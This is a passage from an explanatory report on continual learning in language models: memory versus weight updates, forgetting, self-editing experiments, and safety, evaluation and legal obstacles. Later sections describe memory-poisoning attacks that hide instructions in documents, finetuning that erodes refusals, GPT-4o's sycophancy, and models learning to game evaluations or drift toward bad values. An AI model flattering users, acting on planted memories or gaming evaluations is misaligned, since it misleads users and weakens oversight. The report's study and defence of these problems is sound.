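| Referential resolution | Understanding which rule "the limit we changed in May" means |
| Composition | Combining the rule with the exchange rate for an invoice in dollars |
| Implicit relevance | Asking for a second signature when the user says only "please pay this" |
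| Boundary awareness | Admitting that it does not know the rule for the Paris office |

Retrieval-based and training-based methods both failed systematically. When a question depends on a fact without mentioning it, a search may not find the note containing that fact, and a model trained on the fact may not apply it. Updating the weights would therefore not automatically fix the errors in reading that the previous section described.

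### Where memory is enough

External memory is enough for facts, preferences and explicit rules, provided the system can tell when they apply. It also works for procedures that an agent can write as a program or a checklist, and for learning how a particular database or website is organised. Text has some advantages over weights here, because a firm can read a rule, correct it, delete it when it changes, and give it to the next model. Much of what the accounts assistant has to learn in its first six months is of this kind, so getting better at writing and reading its notes would bring it much closer to doing the job well.

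External memory is a poor substitute for weight updates when the lesson is spread across thousands of small examples and nobody can state it. For example, anyone can write down that Cursor's Tab model should make no suggestion when the chance that the user will accept it is below 25%, but nobody could write down how to estimate that chance for each line of code. The model learned to do that from the reactions of a very large number of users.

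Dorovatas and colleagues therefore propose combining external memory with weight updates. An agent would store new experience outside the weights, where it is useful immediately, and occasionally train the model on whatever proves worth keeping. The weights would change rarely, which should reduce forgetting, and the store would not have to grow forever. The accounts assistant could keep the signature rule in a file indefinitely, but it would have to learn to recognize suspicious invoices by training on many examples.

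## Why is it hard to update weights from deployment experience?

Improving a model's weights through everyday use is much harder than simply changing them. An update can damage skills the model already had, most conversations give no reliable sign of whether the model did well, and the model usually learns too little or the wrong thing from a single experience. Researchers have made progress on all three problems, but mostly with models far smaller than frontier models, and rarely over more than a few updates in a row.

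### How new training damages old skills

Suppose the firm trains the accounts assistant to recognise suspicious invoices and wants to know what this will do to its French. Let $L_{new}(\theta)$ be the model's loss on the invoices, a number that rises as its answers get worse, and let $L_{old}(\theta)$ be its loss on French. Each loss has a gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. One training step moves the weights against the gradient for the invoices, $g_{new}$, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$:

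$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{new}$$

For a small step, the change in the French loss is roughly the dot product of its own gradient, $g_{old}$, and the change in the weights:

$$L_{old}(\theta') - L_{old}(\theta) \approx g_{old}\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = -\eta\; g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on invoices also improves the French, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the French gets worse. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_{new} = (-2, 1)$, $g_{old} = (3, 1)$ and a step size of 0.01. The dot product is $-6 + 1 = -5$, so a training step on invoices raises the French loss by about 0.05 and lowers the invoice loss by about the same amount.

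The approximation leaves out a smaller term that depends on the square of the step size. It matters when the model's French is already about as good as it can get, because $g_{old}$ is then close to zero and almost any change to the weights makes the French slightly worse. One such step does little harm, but thousands of steps on invoices with no French in between can do a lot, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens. Pretraining largely avoids this by mixing all kinds of text. A deployed assistant gets its experience in the order the work arrives, which might mean three weeks of only year-end accounts.

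*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become less serious as models have grown. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks overlap less (their dot product is closer to zero). Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage increases with size. Developers already train language models in successive, very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The small models in most of the experiments below may therefore forget more than a frontier model would.

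Some forgetting is also reversible. The inner layers of a network often still contain the information needed for an earlier task. Retraining the output layers can then restore the skill, but only if someone notices that it has been lost.

### Replay and penalties on drift

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the example above, if the firm gives French and invoices equal weight, the combined gradient is $(1, 2)$. The French loss now falls by about 0.05, but the invoice loss does not change on that step. The gradients will differ on later steps, so the model can still learn both, but more slowly.

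In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that replay is effective but doubt that it scales, because a model has more to rehearse as it gains experience. Modern models also go through many rounds of training, and a developer has to preserve what each round taught, such as general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

Other methods penalise changes to the model. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, trains on

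$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was for earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter for French become expensive to change, while others can move freely. A different penalty, common in reinforcement learning, keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model. Either way, a strong penalty protects old skills partly by preventing new learning.

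Adapters involve a similar trade-off. Earlier research cited by Lin and colleagues found that a model trained with LoRA, a common type of adapter, forgets less than one whose weights are all trained, but also learns less. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests putting a new skill in a removable adapter, which would leave the original model intact. The system would then have to choose the right adapter for each task, much as it has to choose the right note.

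### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid conflict by changing only weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. They started with a 1.3-billion-weight design and replaced one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a handful for each token. For each batch of new text, their method, called sparse memory finetuning, gives slot $i$ the score

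$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads the slot while processing the new text, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which it reads the slot. A slot that the model reads in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot scores highly if the model reads it often for the new text and in few of the ordinary batches. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main test.

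In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Full finetuning, which changes all the weights, lowered its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, by 89%. LoRA lowered it by 71%, and sparse memory finetuning by 11%. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. In a second test, on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, it again learned as much as the others and forgot less.

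These comparisons used a different training algorithm for the sparse method. With that algorithm, LoRA and full finetuning forgot less but also learned less. When all three methods used the same algorithm, the sparse method still forgot the least, so the algorithm explains only part of the difference.

A later test on an existing model was less encouraging. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a Qwen model with half a billion weights and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. They measured forgetting by the model's accuracy on trivia questions and its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

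| Training | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing but learned only about half as much as the others. It also needed a new rule for choosing slots, since Lin and colleagues' rule gained only 0.2 points in the same design. All the gains are small for a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score about 25%. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress.

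Both studies mainly test factual knowledge, much of which an assistant could look up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to try their method on larger models and harder tasks. They hope agents will eventually use such updates to get better at coding through experience.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training lets part of a model learn during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Google's Titans design, in which a memory module makes small changes to its own weights when the input is surprising. The largest version had 760 million weights. After finetuning, a Titans model scored above 90% on a test that requires combining facts scattered across a million tokens. This shows that weights can store a long document compactly, but not that an assistant would be better at accounting a month later.

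*Nested Learning* (2025), a successor from the same researchers, updates some blocks of weights often and others rarely, so that a fast block can absorb a new correction while a slow one keeps older knowledge. The largest model trained from scratch with the resulting architecture, Hope, had 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also adapted a Llama model with 8 billion weights to use these blocks.

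*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Hope's designers (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), says that this approach can postpone forgetting, but that new knowledge still has to fit into the same fixed capacity. The paper therefore adds a sleep phase, in which the model takes in little or no new input. During this phase, the system switches on extra weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller version knows. Google Research described the work for a wider audience in *The sleep framework* (October 2026).

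Behrouz and colleagues tested this consolidation with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the model's pretraining data. An ordinary model that learned the two languages one after the other in its context window lost most of its gains. Hope retained more with each additional consolidation stage, and with three stages it translated both languages almost as well as when it learned only one. Conventional finetuning did worse than learning in context on at least one of the languages. The result is promising, but two languages are a very short sequence compared with months of work.

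### Which conversations went well?

Even if a model never forgot anything, it would still need feedback showing which of its work was worth repeating. Suppose the accounts assistant pays a bill and the user replies "thanks". The user may not have checked the payment. If the payment was a duplicate, an auditor might discover this months later, and the finding might never reach the assistant. Users also complain mostly about mistakes they can see, so a model trained on their complaints could get better at avoiding visible mistakes without making fewer hidden ones.

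A small firm would struggle to measure progress even with a reliable grade for every task. Suppose an update raises the assistant's success rate from 80% to 82%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need to grade about this many tasks for each version:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.82\times0.18)}{(0.82-0.80)^2} \approx 6{,}000$$

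At 50 tasks a day, testing both versions would take 240 days. Cursor avoids this problem because so many programmers use its products.

Some people think the shortage of suitable data starts with initial training. One commenter on the overhang essay calls data the biggest bottleneck, because books and PDFs rarely show anyone failing, receiving feedback and learning from it. In this view, designs like Titans might already manage crude continual learning if developers trained them on records of that process. Reinforcement learning could teach the same ability, but it is expensive and needs open-ended tasks with rewards that the model can't cheat. Another commenter replies that a deployed model's own sessions could provide the data, together with judgements about what is worth learning, but a person or another model would still have to make those judgements.

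Self-distillation gets more out of a correction when there is one. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the correction in its context window. Training then makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{teacher}(\cdot\mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $c$ is the correction, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The teacher provides a target for every token, whereas a thumbs-down gives one judgement on a whole reply. In the accounts department, the teacher would have the rule about two signatures in its context, and the student would learn to follow the rule without being given it.

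Behrouz and colleagues tested a version in which the student learns from its own attempts. This self-distillation raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 76.6%. Conventional training on examples reached 75.5% and reinforcement learning 76.4%. But on the 2025 competition, self-distillation lowered the score from 68.1% to 67.4%. The method also cannot check whether a correction is right, so if the user misremembers the payment rule, the student learns the wrong rule as readily as the correct one.

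### Getting a general lesson from one experience

A model may be unable to use a fact it has trained on. Behrouz and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion weights answered 31.9% of questions correctly before training on the relevant passage and 33.4% afterwards. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with single facts, and trained their model on a whole batch of paraphrases of each one.

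SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains a language model to write its own study material. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and trains on them through an adapter. The system then tests the updated model on questions. In the outer loop, the model trains on the study material that led to better results, so it learns to write more material of that kind.

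With SEAL, accuracy rose to 46.7% after training on one passage and 43.2% after training on 200 passages together. Google's sleep framework includes a related process called dreaming, in which the model generates practice material and learns which material improves it. The full system reached 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200. Without dreaming, it reached only 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the benefit came from the generated material. Both systems still got more than half the questions wrong, even after training on passages that contained the answers. The model also trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so the test doesn't show whether it would retain one passage after later training on the other 199.

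The gains look much larger on abstract puzzles. A model with 1 billion weights solved none with only examples in its context window, 10% with test-time training, 72.5% with SEAL and 80% with the sleep framework. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose from those the model could solve under standard settings. The gap between SEAL and the sleep framework is 7.5 percentage points, and a single puzzle is worth 12.5.

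SEAL and dreaming both need a way to tell whether the model has improved, and an accounts department doesn't supply questions with known answers as a benchmark does. Generated material can also spread a mistake. If the assistant mistook the London office's date format for a general rule, it might write fifty practice examples that apply it to every office.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats forgetting as a smaller problem than the failure to build on earlier learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may deepen her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a huge range of tasks but still can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. If this is right, a model could retain every lesson from its first six months at the firm and still learn slowly in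 the seventh month.

### A model that edited its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-editing experiment mentioned in the first section. The researchers turned off conventional training and gave a Qwen3.5 model access to its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace. The model could measure its internal activity, write code to change some weights, and run the edited version up to 20 times per session. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to keep it.

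The main experiment had eight sessions, five of which ended without a submitted edit. The gains are in percentage points.

| Session | Outcome | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 2.5 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Submitted | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit worth keeping | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | 0.2 each | – |
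| 8 | Submitted | 2.5 | 6.6 |

Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure also ended without a submitted edit. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models made edits that broke them. The edit submitted by the 9-billion-weight model reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The best edit, from session 8, made the same small change to a timing setting in 48 layers. It mainly seems to have helped the model finish more answers, which is different from learning a new subject or the habits of a particular firm. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy.

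Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but this depends on the order in which the sessions happened to run. Each session started afresh, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one. In the reverse order, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 61.3% and 57.8%. The check on reserved problems would not have prevented the drop, because the best edit and the nearly useless one received the same score.

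As of late November, no one had independently replicated the result. The earlier experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a small model, also has limits. The Rio Times reports that Astra stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly but could not improve a small Google model that rarely had this problem. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford AI researcher who did not take part, suggests that Astra could probably make such edits only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people made them.

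### How close is reliable unattended use?

To work unattended, an assistant would have to go through many updates in a row without anyone resetting it or catching its mistakes. Most experiments have not tested this.

| Method | Largest model described above | Longest sequence of updates described above |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages |
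| Titans | 760 million | Within one long input |
| Hope with consolidation | 8 billion | Two languages |
| SEAL | 7 billion | One passage, or 200 in a single run |
| Self-editing | 27 billion | None, since every session started afresh |

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people commonly assume. If a method such as Titans or Hope can transfer lessons from the context window into the weights of large models, and no other major obstacle appears, models could improve suddenly because their other abilities are already in place. The essay compares this to the reasoning models of late 2024, when a new use of reinforcement learning coincided with faster progress on long tasks. It also notes that Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models.

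The argument is strongest on forgetting. Larger models show less interference, sparse updates reduce it further, and Cursor has shown that a company can update all the weights of a capable coding model several times a day. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the new methods will scale, and Hope is a proof of concept. The sleep framework has since produced better results, but on models with at most 8 billion weights.

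Even with a breakthrough in storing lessons, the assistant would still need a way to tell which lessons are true. Cursor gets that information from a large number of users, while the laboratory methods get it from answer keys. It is therefore already practical for a developer to update a model on tasks where success is easy to measure and test each update before release. An assistant that safely retrains itself on one firm's conversations, where nobody has marked the answers right or wrong, is much further off. To show convincingly that this works, researchers would have to update a capable model thousands of times from ordinary work and then test both its new skills and its old ones. None of the methods in the table has passed such a test.

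## Do safety and evaluation concerns hold developers back?

Safety gives developers a good reason to be careful with weight updates, but there is little evidence that it is the main reason they have not released a general-purpose model that learns from its users. A lawyer's October 2026 column in Mint makes the strongest claim for the safety explanation, saying that safety concerns are "probably" all that stops AI companies from shipping such models. On this view, developers already have the technology but hold back because a model that kept learning would soon differ from the one they tested, and they could no longer be confident it was safe.

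### When the tested model is out of date

Fazl Barez's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a government institute that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model is frozen, the result stays valid until the next release, but if the weights keep changing, the result soon applies only to a version that nobody is using.

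Suppose the developer of the accounts assistant updates its weights every day, and a full evaluation takes two weeks. By the time testers finish evaluating one version, users have one that is fourteen updates newer. The developer could hold each version back until its evaluation was complete, but it would then have to run fourteen evaluations at once and train on feedback about a version two weeks old, which Cursor tries to avoid. If 1,000 firms each had their own copy, 14,000 evaluations would be running at any time.

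Quick tests after each update would cost less, but they can miss a slow change. Suppose each daily update raises the share of harmful requests the assistant complies with by 0.1 percentage points, and the quick test can only detect a difference of one point. If the developer compares each version with the previous day's, it will never notice a problem, even after 90 days, when the share has risen by nine points. If it compares each version with the one it fully evaluated, it should notice on about the tenth day. Barez suggests a rule of this kind, in which a model must stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and be evaluated again if it drifts further.

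Testing more often can also make the tests less informative. In her February 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that a model may adapt to evaluations it is given repeatedly, especially if its performance on them feeds back into its learning. She considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually, and says the problem "could be an impediment to deployment".

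### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training its weights, and later training changes the same weights. An update can therefore damage refusals in the way that training on invoices can damage the assistant's French. A common measure of the damage is the attack success rate, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as

$$ASR(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the answer to } x \text{ is unsafe}\big]$$

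where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of harmful requests and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The bracket counts as 1 if a second language model judges the answer to be unsafe, and 0 if not, so the rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. It starts near zero for a model with good safety training. Ordinary finetuning then uses examples of some task, such as sorting invoices. None of them are harmful, but none of them show a refusal either, so nothing in the training corrects the model if its refusals weaken.

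Even training on school maths can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes training two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. With the usual LoRA method, both became substantially less safe, although training on harmful examples did more damage. Screening out dangerous text would not prevent the damage from maths problems. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters can catch openly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless ones that weaken refusals.

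Chan mentions a more drastic case, in which Jack Morris trained GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text. This turned it back into something like a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to behave as an assistant.

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless finetuning suppressed refusals in audio models but left their ability to detect harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that such training disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model. This would explain why safety training is easy to damage and why developers can recover it.

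Feedback from real users could be especially risky, because some of their complaints about refusals are justified. The accounts assistant might refuse to explain invoice fraud to an employee who is trying to prevent it. The developer would want to correct that, but the correction might also make the assistant more willing to help someone commit fraud. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. Barez describes how this could build up over thousands of conversations. If people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, a model that learns from their satisfaction will refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it.

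Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on specific kinds of bad behaviour began to misbehave more broadly. They also cite a model that talked about goblins more often after its trainers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality, which was harmless but is a change that testers would be unlikely to check for.

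Most of the evidence comes from single rounds of finetuning, so it shows that one careless update can do damage, but not that a long series of careful updates must do so. To limit such damage, a developer could mix examples of refusals into every update. *RefusalGuard*'s method preserved safety much better than LoRA while staying competitive at maths. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post by AI safety researchers, suggests adding a little character training, which reinforces the values the developer wants, before each daily release.

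Losing refusals is also a kind of catastrophic forgetting, so this part of the safety explanation overlaps with the capability explanation. Chan suggests that if researchers solved continual learning in the right way, developers could avoid these problems.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

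A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{main} + w\,R_{thumbs}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) With $w = 0.2$, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The preference switches at $w = 0.375$, so a developer can cross the line by changing a single setting, even if every score stays the same.

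In OpenAI's review of the update, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

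This was one planned update with a human review. A model that learned from users' approval automatically could make the same mistake in many small steps, with less review of each. If every user had a separate copy, undoing the mistake by restoring the old weights would also erase whatever each copy had learned.

The case is weaker evidence that such risks stop developers from learning from users. OpenAI still described ratings as a useful signal. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

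### Learning the wrong values at work

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the further possibility that continual learning could change a model's goals. A developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour from initial training, but after release the model would learn from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour becoming less honest about their time, or salespeople getting better at manipulating others. If the firm praised the accounts assistant for paying as little as possible each month, the assistant might learn to invent reasons to dispute invoices.

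A model might also revise its values by reflecting on them. For example, it could notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless and conclude that one always comes first. A system with lasting memory could keep that conclusion, which could spread to many copies if they shared the same memory or weight updates.

This part of the argument is speculative, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether models will reflect on their goals in this way. It describes all of these risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque, meaning that the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested and nobody can read what it has learned.

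### False memories planted by outsiders

External memory has security problems of its own, even though the weights stay fixed. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page so that an assistant stores a false memory about its user. For example, a supplier's document might lead the accounts assistant to record that the firm prefers to pay that supplier early. The document would be gone by the next session, but the false preference could influence every later payment.

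Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested such attacks with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In the worst cases, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi K2.6 stored 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions.

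Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether assistants would retrieve the false memories and act on them in new conversations, without the original document. When a separate program managed the memory, they estimated that the whole attack would succeed in 41% to 74% of conversational tests and in up to 66% of tests with agents. Some defences reduced the number of false memories the models stored, but these defences did not work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted.

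More active memory may increase the danger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit if their designers had made them write and retrieve memories more aggressively. An assistant that saves more of what it reads is more likely to learn the two-signature rule, but also to save something false.

### Testing where a model could end up

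Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the path a learning system takes, which they call its trajectory, as well as its starting point. They describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses). Both can change with experience, so the evaluation should estimate which combinations of the two the system could reach and how likely it is to reach a bad one.

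Before release, testers would run many copies of the model through long simulated histories in what Pacchiardi and colleagues call a sandbox. For the accounts assistant, the histories might cover six months of invoices at simulated firms with different rules and both honest and dishonest users. The testers would pause the learning at regular intervals to run ordinary safety and capability tests. They could then use the results to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy's behaviour was likely to change, given its current state and upcoming inputs.

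Even a large set of simulations would leave some uncertainty. Suppose 200 simulated firms produce no dangerous assistant. If the simulations represent real firms well, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. Among 10,000 real firms, up to about 150 could still have a dangerous copy. An attacker would also look for unusual inputs that the simulations had missed.

Prediction could fail for a deeper reason if learning systems are chaotic, as the weather is. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two starting states grows roughly as

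$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is time and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the speed of growth. If the difference doubled every week, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten weeks. The simulations could also all settle into good behaviour while a rare sequence of experiences led elsewhere, to a bad pattern that was hard to leave. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible, but do not claim that current systems have them.

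They recommend first studying existing systems that learn through context and memory, to find out how serious these problems are. Developers could also make systems easier to predict, for instance by limiting how much experience a copy accumulates, or by pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer forecast its behaviour.

Barez suggests also checking whether the mechanisms inside the model that produce refusals have survived each update. This could be faster than testing thousands of requests, but researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns.

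### Legal duties when a model changes

European and Californian law allow developers to change a model after release, but impose duties on those who do. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model remains the same model when its own provider develops it further after release, so a daily update would not count as a new model each time. However, the provider has to assess and reduce the risks continuously while the model is in use.

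Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It calls for a full assessment before the first release and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before a significant update. Providers do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the current risks. The code also calls for lighter tests, which can be automated, at points the provider defines, such as after a set time or amount of additional training. A developer could therefore combine frequent small updates with occasional full evaluations, though it would have to recognise when many small changes had added up to a significant one.

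Different rules apply when a customer modifies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the customer takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, that threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, far more than an accounts department would use to train its assistant. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties with fines.

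California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This requirement also fits named releases better than constant learning, where each update may be too small to count as substantial.

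Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that both laws regulate models based on the computing power used to train them, a test that becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. He also expects disputes over liability. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate, another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and may know far less than the developer about how to prevent it.

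Uncertainty about who would pay for such harm could make a developer cautious. But the law cannot be why developers first froze their models, since they released frozen models for years before these duties took effect.

### Whether the risks explain what developers do

The case for safety as the main obstacle relies heavily on inferences by outsiders rather than developers' explanations of their own decisions. The columnist in Mint qualifies the claim with "probably", and Chan says only that evaluation could impede deployment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies are somewhat unlikely to release models with unbounded, opaque learning to the public.

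Some people who warn about models that learn after release also think the technology is not ready. Barez describes continual learning at scale in frontier models as "pretty far by AI timelines". Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that computer scientists had yet to make it robust enough for today's language models. If they are right, developers have not had to choose between a working product and safety.

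OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released memory features despite similar concerns. A memory can change an assistant's behaviour after testing, and OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. A model with months of memories is also difficult to test, because evaluators cannot easily recreate the long chain of events behind them. Knowing that a system will differ from the tested version is therefore not enough by itself to stop developers from releasing it.

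Defenders of the safety explanation can reply that text memories are safer than weight updates because people can read, limit and remove them. Barez, by contrast, compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Switching off the memory also restores the model the developer tested. This is a good reply, and it could explain why developers introduced memory in text first. But text is also easier to implement, so that choice does not show whether safety or ease mattered more.

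The advantages of text are also smaller in practice than in principle. ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the assistant still uses, and a user may not notice one false memory among hundreds. A developer could make weight updates reversible by keeping them in a removable adapter, although removing a single lesson from it would still be hard. Cursor's automated tests of each Composer update are much narrower than a full safety evaluation of a frontier model, but the company evidently found the risk acceptable for a capable coding product.

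Safety could still be holding back systems that the public has not seen. According to the forum post, it is plausible that companies will keep their most open-ended learning models internal and release fixed snapshots as often as they can test them. Customers would then see a steady series of new models with frozen weights, just as they would if no such internal system existed.

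## Do cost, privacy and short product cycles hold developers back?

Cost and privacy concerns discourage developers from giving each user separate weights, and frequent new models shorten the useful life of whatever those weights learn. These obstacles are serious for a chatbot with a billion casual users but much weaker for a firm that uses an assistant all day. Several of them would shrink if models learned more efficiently.

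### Why shared weights are cheap to serve

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from its memory. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip can do the arithmetic for many users while it reads the weights once. If the weights take up 14 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, reading them takes about 7 milliseconds, whether the chip is producing a token for one user or for each of 100 users. If those 100 users had separate weights, the chip would have to read 1,400 gigabytes, which would take 0.7 seconds and is more than its memory could hold.

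Providers keep these batches full. *CaraServe* (2024) describes the usual method, in which waiting requests replace finished ones after each step. This works for any mixture of users, as long as they all use the same weights.

Fixed, shared weights also make a product predictable. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's in-house publication that customers trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that behaved differently for each user would be less consistent and harder to secure.

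### What adapters save, and what they still cost

An adapter lets users share most of the weights. In the LoRA method, the output of one layer for an input $x$ is

$$x(W + AB) = xW + xAB$$

where $W$ holds the layer's shared weights, and $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices that belong to one user. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that $A$ has 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows, the two contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The chip can compute $xW$ for the whole batch together and then add each user's $xAB$ separately.

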